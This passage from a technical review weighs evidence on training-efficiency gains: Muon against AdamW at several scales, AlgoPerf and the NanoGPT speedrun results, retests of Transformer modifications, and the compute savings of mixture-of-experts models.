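It is less clear that a wrong rule for choosing settings did produce Wen and colleagues' lower figure of 1.1×. They predicted their settings from smaller searches rather than holding them constant. Comparing their 1.1× with Qiu and colleagues' 1.4× also exaggerates the disagreement, because the 1.1× comes from runs at 8× the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, while Qiu and colleagues trained at 1×. At 1×, Wen and colleagues' largest Muon model reached a loss 0.019 lower than AdamW's, which is a speedup of about 1.2× when converted using AdamW's loss curve.

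The gap between 1.2× and 1.4× remains unexplained. Batch size probably makes it harder to explain, because Qiu and colleagues used batches of only 131,000 tokens and small batches tend to hurt Muon. They describe their 1.4× as a lower bound for that reason. However, they left the optimizer's own arithmetic out of the compute count, and that arithmetic is a larger share of the total when batches are small. They also predicted their AdamW settings at 1.4 billion parameters, unlike Wen and colleagues at 1.2 billion, though they checked that doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay did not help.

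### Moonshot, Essential AI and the move to larger models

Four comparisons use larger models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports Moonshot's, and the paper already mentioned reports Essential AI's. Lucas Lingle describes a third in *AdamW or Muon?*, on a personal blog. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports NVIDIA's.

| Run by | Largest comparison | Tokens per batch | AdamW's settings | Muon's result |
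| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | 16 billion parameters (2.2 billion active), 1.2 trillion tokens | 17 to 34 million | Same as Muon's | Ahead on 10 of 11 benchmarks |
| Essential AI | 4 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 128,000 to 16 million across the study | Carried up from sweeps at 1 billion and below | 10 to 15% fewer tokens |
| Lingle | 4.7 billion parameters, 105 billion tokens | 2 million | Separate learning-rate sweep at full size | Loss lower by 0.006 in equal time |
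| NVIDIA | 72 billion parameters (8 billion active), 1 trillion tokens | 25 million for AdamW, 50 million for Muon | Learning rate matched to Muon's, other settings not retuned for large batches | Lower loss in about half the steps |

Moonshot's 2× comes from five ordinary models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, not from the 16-billion-parameter model in the table. Moonshot searched for AdamW's best settings and reused them for Muon with rescaled updates. Qiu and colleagues object that the rescaling is wrong as width changes. The error is small over Moonshot's range, since the published settings make Muon's effective step only about 13% larger in the widest model than in the narrowest. Poor settings for Muon would also make the gain look smaller. If 2× is too high, the more likely reason is that AdamW's learning rates were too low, as Wen and colleagues suggested.

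In Moonshot's fitted curves, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks as compute grows, because AdamW's curve is slightly steeper. The fitted loss is 2.506 × C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608 × C^(−0.054) for AdamW, where the size of the losses implies that C is compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each). By these curves, AdamW needs 2.2 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss at the smallest model's compute, and 2.0 times as much at the largest's. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what Meta used to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, the ratio would be 1.3. But the rounding of the exponents alone allows anything from 1.0 to 1.7 at that scale, so we can't tell from the curves whether the gain lasts.

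Moonshot also saw an advantage fade when it trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The original Muon, without weight decay, learned faster than AdamW at first, but some of the model's weights grew too large and the lead faded. With weight decay added, Muon finished ahead of both AdamW and the original version. This supports Qiu and colleagues' view that a gain can fade because of faulty settings.

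Moonshot trained the 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model once with Muon and once with AdamW, using the same settings, and compared the two at 1.2 trillion tokens, before the learning rate had finished decaying. The Muon model scored much higher in coding (37.2 against 29.3 on HumanEval) and about the same in general knowledge (60.4 against 60.2 on MMLU). The AdamW model scored higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (45.3 against 43.2). Moonshot then used Muon to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. NVIDIA also lists GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon, and Xin lists Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

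Essential AI's gain was much closer to Wen and colleagues' than to Moonshot's, and it did not decline with model size. AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon to reach a loss of 3.2, whether the model had 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters. Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so the same 2-billion-token difference is, if anything, a larger percentage of their training. But the 4-billion-parameter model trained on only 0.6 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, and short runs tend to favour Muon.

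Essential AI's stronger result is that Muon keeps its advantage over AdamW with large batches. Developers can finish training sooner by spreading larger batches over more chips, but beyond some batch size the model learns less from each token. Essential AI trained models of 500 million parameters at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, and Muon reached the same losses sooner than AdamW on the same number of chips. Both optimizers lose efficiency with very large batches, but in tests at 1 billion parameters, Muon's relative saving in tokens held steady or grew as the batch grew.

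### NVIDIA's runs with very large batches

Khona and colleagues tested Muon on two models at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than a hundred times the compute of Moonshot's largest scaling-law run. The smaller model had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. The larger had 72 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens. Muon had the lower training loss on the smaller model at equal batch size, and on the larger model even with batches twice as big.

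This is evidence against Wen and colleagues' extrapolation that AdamW would overtake Muon at 7 billion parameters, but it does not refute it. NVIDIA's smallest batch was 25 million tokens, which should favour Muon. The company also adopted Moonshot's rescaling, so neither optimizer had its own learning-rate search. When Khona and colleagues doubled AdamW's batch, its results got worse, but they kept its averaging constants (β₁, β₂) and ε unchanged and left tuning them to future work. Some of AdamW's trouble with large batches may therefore come from these untuned settings.

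The benchmark scores are mixed:

| Benchmark | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon, same batch | 30B, Muon, 3× batch | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon, 2× batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Commonsense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

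On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon gained 4.5 points in coding and lost 3.3 in mathematics. Differences of this size may mean little, because when Khona and colleagues repeated the Muon run in a less precise number format, the mathematics average rose by 2.4 points even though the loss got slightly worse. The 72-billion-parameter comparison also changed more than the optimizer, since the Muon run used a bigger batch and a schedule that increased the batch size in stages early in training.

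NVIDIA's gain was mainly a tolerance of large batches. Training on a trillion tokens takes 40,000 steps with batches of 25 million tokens, and 20,000 with batches of 50 million. With enough chips, doubling the batch size could nearly halve the training time, although the model still processes the same number of tokens and the compute bill hardly changes.

SOAP failed at this scale before it succeeded. It rotates each gradient into a set of axes calculated from past gradients, then applies Adam's steps along those axes. To save time, the standard code recalculates the axes only every ten steps or so, and it leaves out the current gradient. With large batches, the gradients change quickly early in training, so the axes were out of date. A 621-million-parameter model had a series of loss spikes but recovered, while an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model diverged and ended up far worse than AdamW.

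Recalculating the axes at every step fixed this only when Khona and colleagues also included the current gradient. They then removed the remaining spikes by estimating the axes with KL-Shampoo, a more stable method. The repaired SOAP had a slightly lower loss than Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model, and they recommend it where memory allows. But it is more computationally demanding than the version of SOAP that earlier studies tested on small models, and it works differently, so the speedups they reported can't be assumed to carry over.

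### Whether fewer tokens mean less time

Lingle's test is the only one of the four with equal training time and a separate learning-rate sweep for each optimizer at full size. Muon's steps took longer, so Lingle trained with AdamW for 50,000 steps and Muon for 43,000, and let both learning rates decay fully. The final loss was 2.237 with Muon and 2.243 with AdamW. That difference corresponds to a speedup of about 1.02× to 1.1× in time, depending on how steeply AdamW's loss was still falling. The Muon run also used 14% fewer tokens, so its speedup in tokens was roughly 1.2× to 1.3×.

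A loss difference of 0.006 between two single runs is weak evidence. Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, found that loss varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.005 at 760 million parameters. If Lingle's set-up was as noisy, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Yu and colleagues, at the Korean company NAVER, retuned every optimizer's learning rate at each of three sizes. Muon finished below AdamW by 0.057, 0.042 and 0.041, and SOAP by slightly more. They also timed how long each optimizer took to reach AdamW's final loss:

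| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | SOAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 23.8 minutes | 22.9 minutes | 32.1 minutes |
| 350 million | 3.04 hours | 2.95 hours | 4.56 hours |
| 760 million | 10.55 hours | 11.12 hours | 22.66 hours |

By this measure, Muon saves no time over AdamW at 760 million parameters, and SOAP takes more than twice as long because the computation needed to recalculate its axes grows with the cube of the width. The measure somewhat understates the speed of both optimizers. Muon passed AdamW's final loss at about step 24,000 of 29,550, while its learning rate was still falling. A shorter run with a complete learning-rate decay would have reached that loss sooner.

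Muon's extra time per step depends heavily on the size of the job. It more than halved the training speed of Akhtar and colleagues' tiny language models, but Muon steps took only about 15% longer than AdamW steps in Lingle's runs and in those of Yu and colleagues. In NVIDIA's timings, switching to Muon reduced the rate of useful model arithmetic by only 2% for Kimi K2 on 256 NVIDIA processors and by 4% for a 30-billion-parameter model on eight. One reason is that Muon orthogonalizes each matrix once per step however many tokens the batch holds, so the extra time is a smaller share of the step when batches are larger. With NVIDIA's overheads, a 1.1× speedup measured in tokens would be a speedup of roughly 1.06× to 1.08× in training time.

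Both of those models are mixtures of experts, which suit Muon because their matrices are small. *Dion* (2025) considers a dense model, Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters. In theory, Muon would add only 0.5% to the arithmetic of training it. But Meta split the work so that up to 1,024 processors (8 × 128) could share one matrix, and Moonshot's published code makes processors repeat some of Muon's calculations. If all 1,024 repeated all of them, Muon would require about five times as much arithmetic as the rest of training.

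*Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's low overhead to favourable circumstances. Kimi K2 has only one layer without experts, Moonshot's way of dividing the model among processors happened to spread Muon's work evenly, and its software stored most matrices whole, which newer versions no longer do. Both Dion papers propose alternatives to Muon with lower overhead, which creates an incentive to stress Muon's overhead. NVIDIA has since released software that removes the dependence on the old storage format by assigning whole layers to processors. However, it has published Muon timings only for mixture-of-experts models.

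## Timed public tests: AlgoPerf and the NanoGPT speedrun

Muon usually reaches a given loss with fewer tokens than AdamW, but in some careful comparisons it took just as long to get there. Timed public contests measure training time directly. Everyone trains to the same target on the same kind of hardware, and the fastest run wins. AlgoPerf compares training algorithms on a fixed set of tasks. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun all train one small language model and may change almost anything about it.

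### Why fewer steps can take more time

A method can need fewer steps and still take longer if each step is slow enough. In the AlgoPerf results that Kasimbeg and colleagues published in 2026, one version of Muon took 1.96 times as long per step as the baseline on an ad-click prediction task. It would have had to finish in about half as many steps to match the baseline's training time.

Software also affects the time per step. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that a speech-recognition model ran twice as fast in the machine-learning library PyTorch as in another library, JAX. PyTorch had a GPU program written specially for that kind of model, and JAX at first did not.

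Tuning also takes time, which many papers leave out. Suppose an optimizer gives a 1.3× speedup, but its user has to try ten settings at full size to find a good one, while the old optimizer works on the first try. The nine wasted runs take as long as about seven runs of the old optimizer. Each run with the good setting saves about 0.23 of an old run, so the user breaks even after 30 of them. Tuning on small models is much faster, but the settings may not suit the large model.

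### Gains that disappeared in runs of equal length

In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) retested six methods that were said to speed up training. They found that the papers behind four of the six had compared a finished run of the new method with an unfinished run of the baseline. Suppose both methods train for 100,000 steps and end at the same loss, but the new one takes 8 hours and the baseline takes 10. If they are compared at 8 hours, the baseline's learning rate is still falling, so the baseline looks worse than it would have in a run planned to last 8 hours.

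They gave every method 6, 12 or 24 hours of training and decayed the learning rate fully by the end of each run. Because timings vary between machines, they calculated training time by multiplying the number of steps by the average time per step on one reference system. They trained BERT and T5, older language models that learn by filling in missing text, using a single GPU for each run.

Layer stacking, which trains a shallow model first and then copies its layers to make a deeper one, did help in short runs. On a test of following written instructions, T5 scored as follows:

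| Training time | Baseline | Layer stacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| 12 hours | 38.3 | 39.2 |
| 24 hours | 39.5 | 38.9 |

Two other methods, selective backprop and RHO loss, are meant to pick the most useful training examples. After 24 hours, their validation losses were 2.18 and 2.16, against 2.10 for the baseline. RHO loss did slightly better than the baseline (2.19 against 2.21) in a 12-hour test that ignored the time spent choosing examples. With that time included, the run would have taken about 5.3 times as long.

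The optimizers Lion and Sophia scored 71.4 and 72.3 on a set of language tasks where AdamW scored 77.9. These results deserve less weight. Wen and colleagues later found that Lion was at most 5% slower than a tuned AdamW, so its large deficit here suggests that the BERT set-up suited it badly.

### How AlgoPerf works

Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) argued in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* that progress on training algorithms had stalled because the field had no convincing way to compare them. They designed AlgoPerf with a working group at MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks.

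AlgoPerf's tasks, called workloads, include image classification, speech recognition, translation and MRI reconstruction. Each has a fixed dataset, model, target and time limit. Entrants supply only the training algorithm and cannot change the model. They may choose a batch size for each workload, but the rest of the algorithm must work on all of them.

There are two sets of rules for tuning:

- **External tuning:** the entrant supplies a range of hyperparameters. The organizers draw five settings from it, run them all and keep the fastest time. They do this five times and take the median.
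- **Self-tuning:** the entrant supplies one configuration for all workloads, and any tuning during the run counts as training time.

The organizers score a submission by dividing its time on each workload by the fastest submission's time. If the ratio is t, the submission in effect earns (4 − t)/3 points on that workload, and its score is the average over all workloads. The fastest submission earns 1 point, and one that takes twice as long earns 0.67. A submission that misses the target or takes more than four times as long earns nothing, so missing a target lowers the score far more than being somewhat slow.

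### The 2025 competition

The first AlgoPerf competition drew 18 submissions from 10 teams, and scoring them took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs. A version of Shampoo won under external tuning, cutting training time by about 28% on average compared with Nesterov AdamW, a speedup of about 1.4×. This is good evidence for matrix-based optimizers, because the timing includes their slower steps and the workloads cover many kinds of model. Shampoo won by performing reliably across the eight workloads, although it was the fastest on only two of them and took more than twice as long as the leader on translation.

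Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the usual falling learning rate with an average of the parameters over the run, won under the self-tuning rules. It was the only entry to beat the baseline, cutting training time by about 8%. It also took about 10% less time than the external-tuning baseline on the seven workloads both completed, even though that baseline had five attempts at each.

To discourage overfitting, the organizers also tested submissions on hidden variants of six workloads. A submission that failed on a variant lost its points for the original workload. Ignoring the variants would have changed the ranking only by swapping two submissions. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping the variants to save money, but noted that the threat of hidden tests may have kept entrants from overfitting.

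### The 2026 results

The second set of results covers 13 self-tuning submissions on newer GPUs. It adds a language model as a ninth workload. Six of the submissions show the main pattern:

| Submission | Rank | Score | Targets reached, out of 9 | Rank with targets 10% easier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, PyTorch | 1 | 0.568 | 6 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix set up as AdamW, PyTorch | 2 | 0.519 | 6 | 7 |
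| Schedule-Free AdamW, JAX | 5 | 0.441 | 5 | 1 |
| Muon, PyTorch | 6 | 0.423 | 4 | 4 |
| Muon, JAX | 10 | 0.285 | 3 | 9 |
| AdEMAMix, PyTorch | 12 | 0.246 | 3 | 2 |

The runner-up was meant to use AdEMAMix but amounted to a well-tuned AdamW. It phased in AdEMAMix's slower average of past gradients over 500,000 steps, but no workload was expected to last more than about 113,000, so the slower average never had much effect. The runner-up beat Muon, Lion and the real AdEMAMix.

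Muon placed sixth because it missed five of the nine targets. A submission that reaches only four can score at most 0.444, and Muon scored 0.423, so it was close to the fastest time on each target it reached. Kasimbeg and colleagues therefore rescored the submissions with easier targets, and Muon rose to first place when they relaxed every target by 12%.

That result depends on how far the target is relaxed. At 10%, Muon was only fourth, and AdEMAMix jumped from twelfth to second. The same percentage is far more lenient on some workloads than on others. With a 10% easier target, the baseline needs about 5% of its usual time on click prediction but about 75% on language modelling. So the relaxed ranking partly favours optimizers that learn fast early in a run, as Muon does.

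On the language model alone, Muon reached the original target in 32% of the time limit, the AdamW-like entry in 38% and the real AdEMAMix in 27%. These figures imply speedups over the AdamW-like entry of about 1.2× for Muon and 1.4× for AdEMAMix. The PyTorch version of the overall winner missed this target.

Its JAX version did reach the target, but the two versions differed so much that the same algorithm came first in one library and fifth in the other, a serious problem for a timed contest. On one speech-recognition workload, Schedule-Free AdamW ran about 5.5 times as fast per step in PyTorch as in JAX, where a bug had forced the organizers to switch off the faster code. On the image classifier ResNet, it ran about 2.4 times as fast in JAX, and the organizers do not yet know why.

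For Muon, hyperparameters mattered more than software. Starting from the JAX version, Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Moving to PyTorch raised the score by 0.012, splitting the orthogonalization between GPUs instead of repeating all of it on each one added 0.017, and switching to the PyTorch entry's hyperparameters added 0.109.

Rescoring the AlgoPerf contest by steps instead of seconds moved no submission by more than one place. This is weaker evidence than it seems that time per step had little effect on the rankings, because submissions that had run out of time still counted as failures, and slow steps do the most damage in those cases.

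The most useful result for someone choosing an optimizer comes from a separate experiment with 100 settings for each of four optimizers. Kasimbeg and colleagues divided each workload's time limit by the time an optimizer needed, extrapolating some of the unfinished runs, and averaged the results:

| Optimizer | Best setting for each workload | One setting for all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 |
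| Nesterov AdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 |

With separate tuning for every workload, Muon scored about 1.3 times as high as Nesterov AdamW. With a single setting, it scored slightly lower. Careful researchers can therefore disagree about Muon simply because they allow different amounts of tuning. (DiLoCo, which takes an extra averaging step every 50 to 150 ordinary ones, rarely failed outright. But the experiment varied its learning rate only about threefold and Nesterov AdamW's 500-fold, so it had fewer chances to fail.)

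### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun's only task is to train a language model on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, to a validation loss of 3.28 or less using eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The target comes from a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The first run, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. Unlike in AlgoPerf, entrants can change the model, the optimizer and the software all at once.

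Keller Jordan and others keep the code and records in a public repository, *modded-nanogpt*. Everyone must use the same 10,485,760 validation tokens. Loss varies between runs, so entrants must submit enough logs to show that their average loss is at most 3.28, at a significance level of 0.01. That means results this good would occur less than 1% of the time if the true average were above 3.28. The rules also forbid extra compiler settings.

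Muon first appeared publicly as the third record. The record time had fallen to three minutes by January 2025 and to 86 seconds by March 2026. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists later records of 67.6 and 39.9 seconds and describes a 6.7-second run from October 2026 that used a very different approach.

### Where the speedup came from

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records up to March 2026 with the help of an AI coding tool. Together, the records made training 31 times as fast. Changes that METR judged shallow or moderate, such as installing a newer library or adjusting a schedule, account for a speedup of about 21×. Since speedups multiply, the deeper ideas, including Muon, contributed only about 1.5×.

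METR also traced where the ideas came from:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
| --- | --- |
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× |

Most of the 31× speedup therefore came from catching up, as contestants started with a deliberately plain model and added techniques that other researchers already used. The slowing pace fits this explanation. The first 20 records made training about 15× faster in eight months, and the next 57 made it about 2.1× faster again in fourteen months. Based on how long two regular contributors told METR their improvements took, each further 1% required about 16 hours of work.

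The record list leaves out everything that failed, so it can't tell us how often a promising idea works.

### A yearly rate of 1.6×

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) used the speedrun to estimate that training methods improve by about 1.6× a year, measured in FLOP, when the dataset and model size stay fixed.

The annual rate depends heavily on the time period used. The contest produced its roughly 30-fold gain in less than two years, or more than 6× a year. But Gundlach treats the starting model as typical of 2019, when GPT-2 came out, and spreads the gain over the seven years to 2026, which gives about 1.6× a year (the seventh root of 30). The longer period is more sensible because so many of the techniques were imported from work done in those years.

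Gundlach and colleagues' earlier experiments gave almost the same rate as the speedrun, 1.58×, for models of similar compute between 2012 and 2023. But the two estimates differ for 2019 to 2023, the years they both cover, which weakens this support. The experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× over those years, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that the speedrun includes tricks that work only at its scale, and that the experiments missed some innovations.

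Gundlach also compared time savings with FLOP savings, using AI models to estimate the FLOP used in each record run. Nearly all the saved time came from doing less arithmetic, and everything else contributed a speedup of only about 1.1× over the whole contest. If that holds elsewhere, studies that count only FLOP miss little of the total speedup.

The 1.1× figure is probably a net effect. Brunborg's list includes records whose only listed changes are to software, such as faster GPU programs, PyTorch upgrades and better communication between chips. From January 2025 to March 2026 alone, the speedups from these records multiply to about 1.2×. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes about 9 of the 28 seconds saved in one stretch of 2025 to engineering. Other changes may have cut FLOP but used the GPUs less efficiently, which would cancel part of the gain from software.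 Errors in the FLOP estimates could also explain the gap.

Before 2024, software may have mattered much more. The speedrun's first model already ran on well-optimized code, so the contest could not measure earlier improvements. Gundlach estimates a total cost reduction of about 75× since the original GPT-2, while Parker Whitfill estimates a 707× speedup on fixed hardware. According to METR, the two agree that FLOP efficiency improved by 1.6× to 1.7× a year, so most of the nearly tenfold difference must come from how they treat factors other than FLOPs.

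### What carried over to larger models

According to Gundlach, the speedrun's methods gave similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger ones in the small model. The contest has a second track based on a 350-million-parameter model, and most of the progress there came from applying the small track's methods in a single step. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), credits the speedrun with many of the improvements in a separate project that trains models to GPT-2's level.

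This is encouraging, but it tests all the changes together. Some could have stopped helping at 1.5 billion parameters while others made up for them, and Jordan has said that some are unlikely to work in larger models. Muon is the only speedrun invention with a long record of separate tests, and their results conflict on whether its speedup shrinks as models grow.

### What overfitting would look like

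A speedrun method is overfitted if it helps with the speedrun's dataset, model size and stopping point but does little elsewhere. The obvious sign would be that its lead over a tuned baseline shrinks when someone changes the dataset or trains for longer. An optimizer that learns fast and then levels off can still set a record, because timing stops when validation loss reaches 3.28.

Some records are plainly specific to the contest. One came from lowering the limit on documents per batch to match FineWeb, which saved 0.6%, and another from ruling out impossible continuations of a token during validation, which saved 0.4%. Both savings are small, but there are nearly 100 records, and small adjustments add up.

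Every entrant also uses the same validation text. The significance test guards against a lucky set of runs, but it can't detect a method that happens to suit those 10 million tokens. Picking the best of many noisy trials can also produce false gains. Two AI agents had apparently beaten a record, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their code.

Brunborg's 6.7-second run uses the machine's CPUs, which earlier record runs left mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On rare passages, such as excerpts from *Moby-Dick*, the loss was between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases.

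This may well be a useful technique, since real text repeats itself. But a model that gets part of its score from a lookup table may have learned less about everything the table lacks, so a loss of 3.28 may no longer indicate the same ability as before. Tests on tasks with little repeated text would help settle this. The answer also matters for the yearly rate, because replacing the 2026 time with 6.7 seconds in the seven-year calculation, using time as a proxy for FLOP, would raise the result from about 1.6× a year to about 2.4×.

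## Changes to model architecture

A new optimizer affects only training, but a new architecture also changes how much memory the finished model needs and how much computation it uses for each answer. An architecture can be more efficient by one measure and less efficient by another, so which architecture wins a comparison often depends on what the researchers hold equal.

### What the comparison holds equal

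Each Transformer layer has two parts. Attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Most of the changes discussed here replace or adjust one of these parts.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a dense model, which uses all of its 14 billion parameters to process every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion. The mixture-of-experts model does about a fifth of the arithmetic per token but takes up more than twice the memory. A researcher who wants to match arithmetic would compare it with a dense model of 3 billion parameters, which it should beat easily. One who wants to match memory would compare it with a dense model of 30 billion, which would probably beat it. Matching arithmetic matters more to a company short of training compute, while matching memory matters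 more to someone who has to fit the model on a single machine.

Swapping one kind of layer for another can also change a model's size by accident. According to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), a standard Mamba-2 layer has more parameters than the attention layer it replaces. A model with Mamba-2 layers might therefore do better just because it is bigger, so the paper shrinks the Mamba-2 layers to match the attention layers in size.

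### Forty modifications in one codebase

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one Google codebase. They trained every variant for the same number of steps on the same text, with the baseline's hyperparameters in nearly all cases, and kept either the parameters or the arithmetic roughly equal where they could. These are some of their results:

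| Model | Parameters | Operations (trillions) | Steps per second | Final loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline Transformer | 223 million | 11.1 | 3.50 | 1.838 |
| SwiGLU | 223 million | 11.1 | 3.53 | 1.789 |
| RMSNorm | 223 million | 11.1 | 3.68 | 1.821 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 million | 16.3 | 2.24 | 1.821 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.1 billion | 11.7 | 3.18 | 1.758 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 million | 40.0 | 0.88 | 2.053 |

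Most of the changes did not help. Some that did were small modifications, such as SwiGLU (a different activation function in the feed-forward network) and RMSNorm (a simpler way to rescale a layer's inputs). Others that helped added parameters or slowed training. The mixture of softmaxes, a more elaborate output layer, matched RMSNorm's loss but ran 36% slower than the baseline, so its gain over the baseline would probably disappear if both were trained for the same amount of time.

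Methods invented in Google's own codebase, including the Switch Transformer, also did unusually well. Narang and colleagues suspect that many improvements depend on details of their inventors' codebases. But the people who wrote Google's code may simply have been good at finding improvements. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper, had proposed SwiGLU and an early mixture-of-experts layer.

Implementation errors probably don't explain the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. Poor tuning is harder to rule out. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly, and its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182 at that stage. For the other methods, they argue that a useful change should work without special tuning.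 That standard seems too strict, since Muon, which gives real gains, does badly with settings meant for AdamW.

### Retests in larger models

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at the Chinese company Tencent, reported in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters with 19 mostly newer modifications and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Three baseline runs averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

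Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. With 19 tests, some could do so by chance, and only two gains remained significant after correcting for this. Softpick, which sets the weakest attention weights to zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which rescales inputs at different places in the layer, gained 0.7. However, HybridNorm broke down during training in all three runs at 3 billion parameters.

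Even Softpick's gain is less certain than it looks, because the correction relied on a standard deviation estimated from only three runs. A t-test on three Softpick runs and three baseline runs accounts for that uncertainty and gives p = 0.0053, which is above the 0.0026 threshold for 19 tests.

The paper's title, however, is too pessimistic about the larger models. Zhao and colleagues chose seven modifications that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and retested them at 3 billion. All seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They ran the baseline only once at that size, so an unlucky run could have inflated all seven gains. But even the smallest gain is more than four times the standard deviation measured in the smaller models.

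Two features of the set-up may also have made some modifications look less effective than they are. All the models used a learning rate of 0.0003, about a seventh of the best rate that Wen and colleagues found for AdamW on models of a similar size, so the tests could not detect the benefit of a modification that mainly makes higher learning rates safe. Zhao and colleagues also tested HyperConnections, which adds parallel paths between layers, without part of its original design because their shared code could not support it.

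The same study shows that converting loss into compute can badly understate the harm a change does. Replacing the softmax function in attention with a sigmoid raised the loss by 2.4%, which, with a scaling exponent of 0.05, corresponds to losing about 40% of the training compute. But the benchmark average fell by 16 points, far more than that loss of compute would suggest, since the 3-billion-parameter baseline used about 2.5 times the compute of the smaller one and scored only 1.6 points higher.

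### How a mixture of experts works

The sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts layer, called experts, take the place of the feed-forward network, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 256 such experts in most of its layers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the procedure for a token represented by the vector u:

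1. Score each expert i as s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i), where e_i is a vector learned for that expert.
2. Select the eight experts with the highest values of s_i + b_i, where b_i is a balancing term.
3. Divide each selected score s_i by the sum of all eight, which gives the weights g_i.
4. Add to u the output of one shared expert, which processes every token, and the weighted sum of the eight selected experts' outputs.

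After each training step, the software lowers b_i for overused experts and raises it for underused ones. Without a correction like this, the router may send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion of them per token. Epoch AI calculates from the published configuration that the routed experts hold 653 billion of the total. Training compute depends mainly on the active parameters, and memory depends on the total.

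### Seven times as efficient, or 1.4 times

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the compute-equivalent gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones. The test model, from the Chinese company Ant Group, had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active. It reached a slightly lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, a gain of more than 7× in compute. However, it needed nearly three times as much memory as the dense model.

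*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compared a mixture of experts with a dense model that had the same total number of parameters. At 2 billion parameters and equal compute, the mixture of experts had a lower loss only when between about 15% and 48% of its parameters were active. At the best setting, 20%, its loss was 0.0064 bits per character below the dense model's. A second dense model, with 1.8 times the compute, had a loss 0.0049 below that of the mixture of experts. By interpolation, a dense model would need about 1.4 times the compute to match the mixture of experts.

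| What the models share | Mixture of experts | Dense model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training tokens | 0.85 billion active, 17.5 billion total | 6.1 billion | Over 7× less compute for about the same loss |
| Total parameters and compute | About 0.4 billion active, 2 billion total | 2 billion | Gain of about 1.4×, with 4.6 times the tokens |
| Active parameters and a small token budget | 20 million active, up to 48 million total | 20 million | Dense model wins |

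The extra tokens matter for developers who are running out of good text. Li and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models, repeating data to supply the extra tokens. The loss rose only slightly, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 32.9 to 24.6, about what guessing would give. A dense model trained with about twice the compute scored 31.3.

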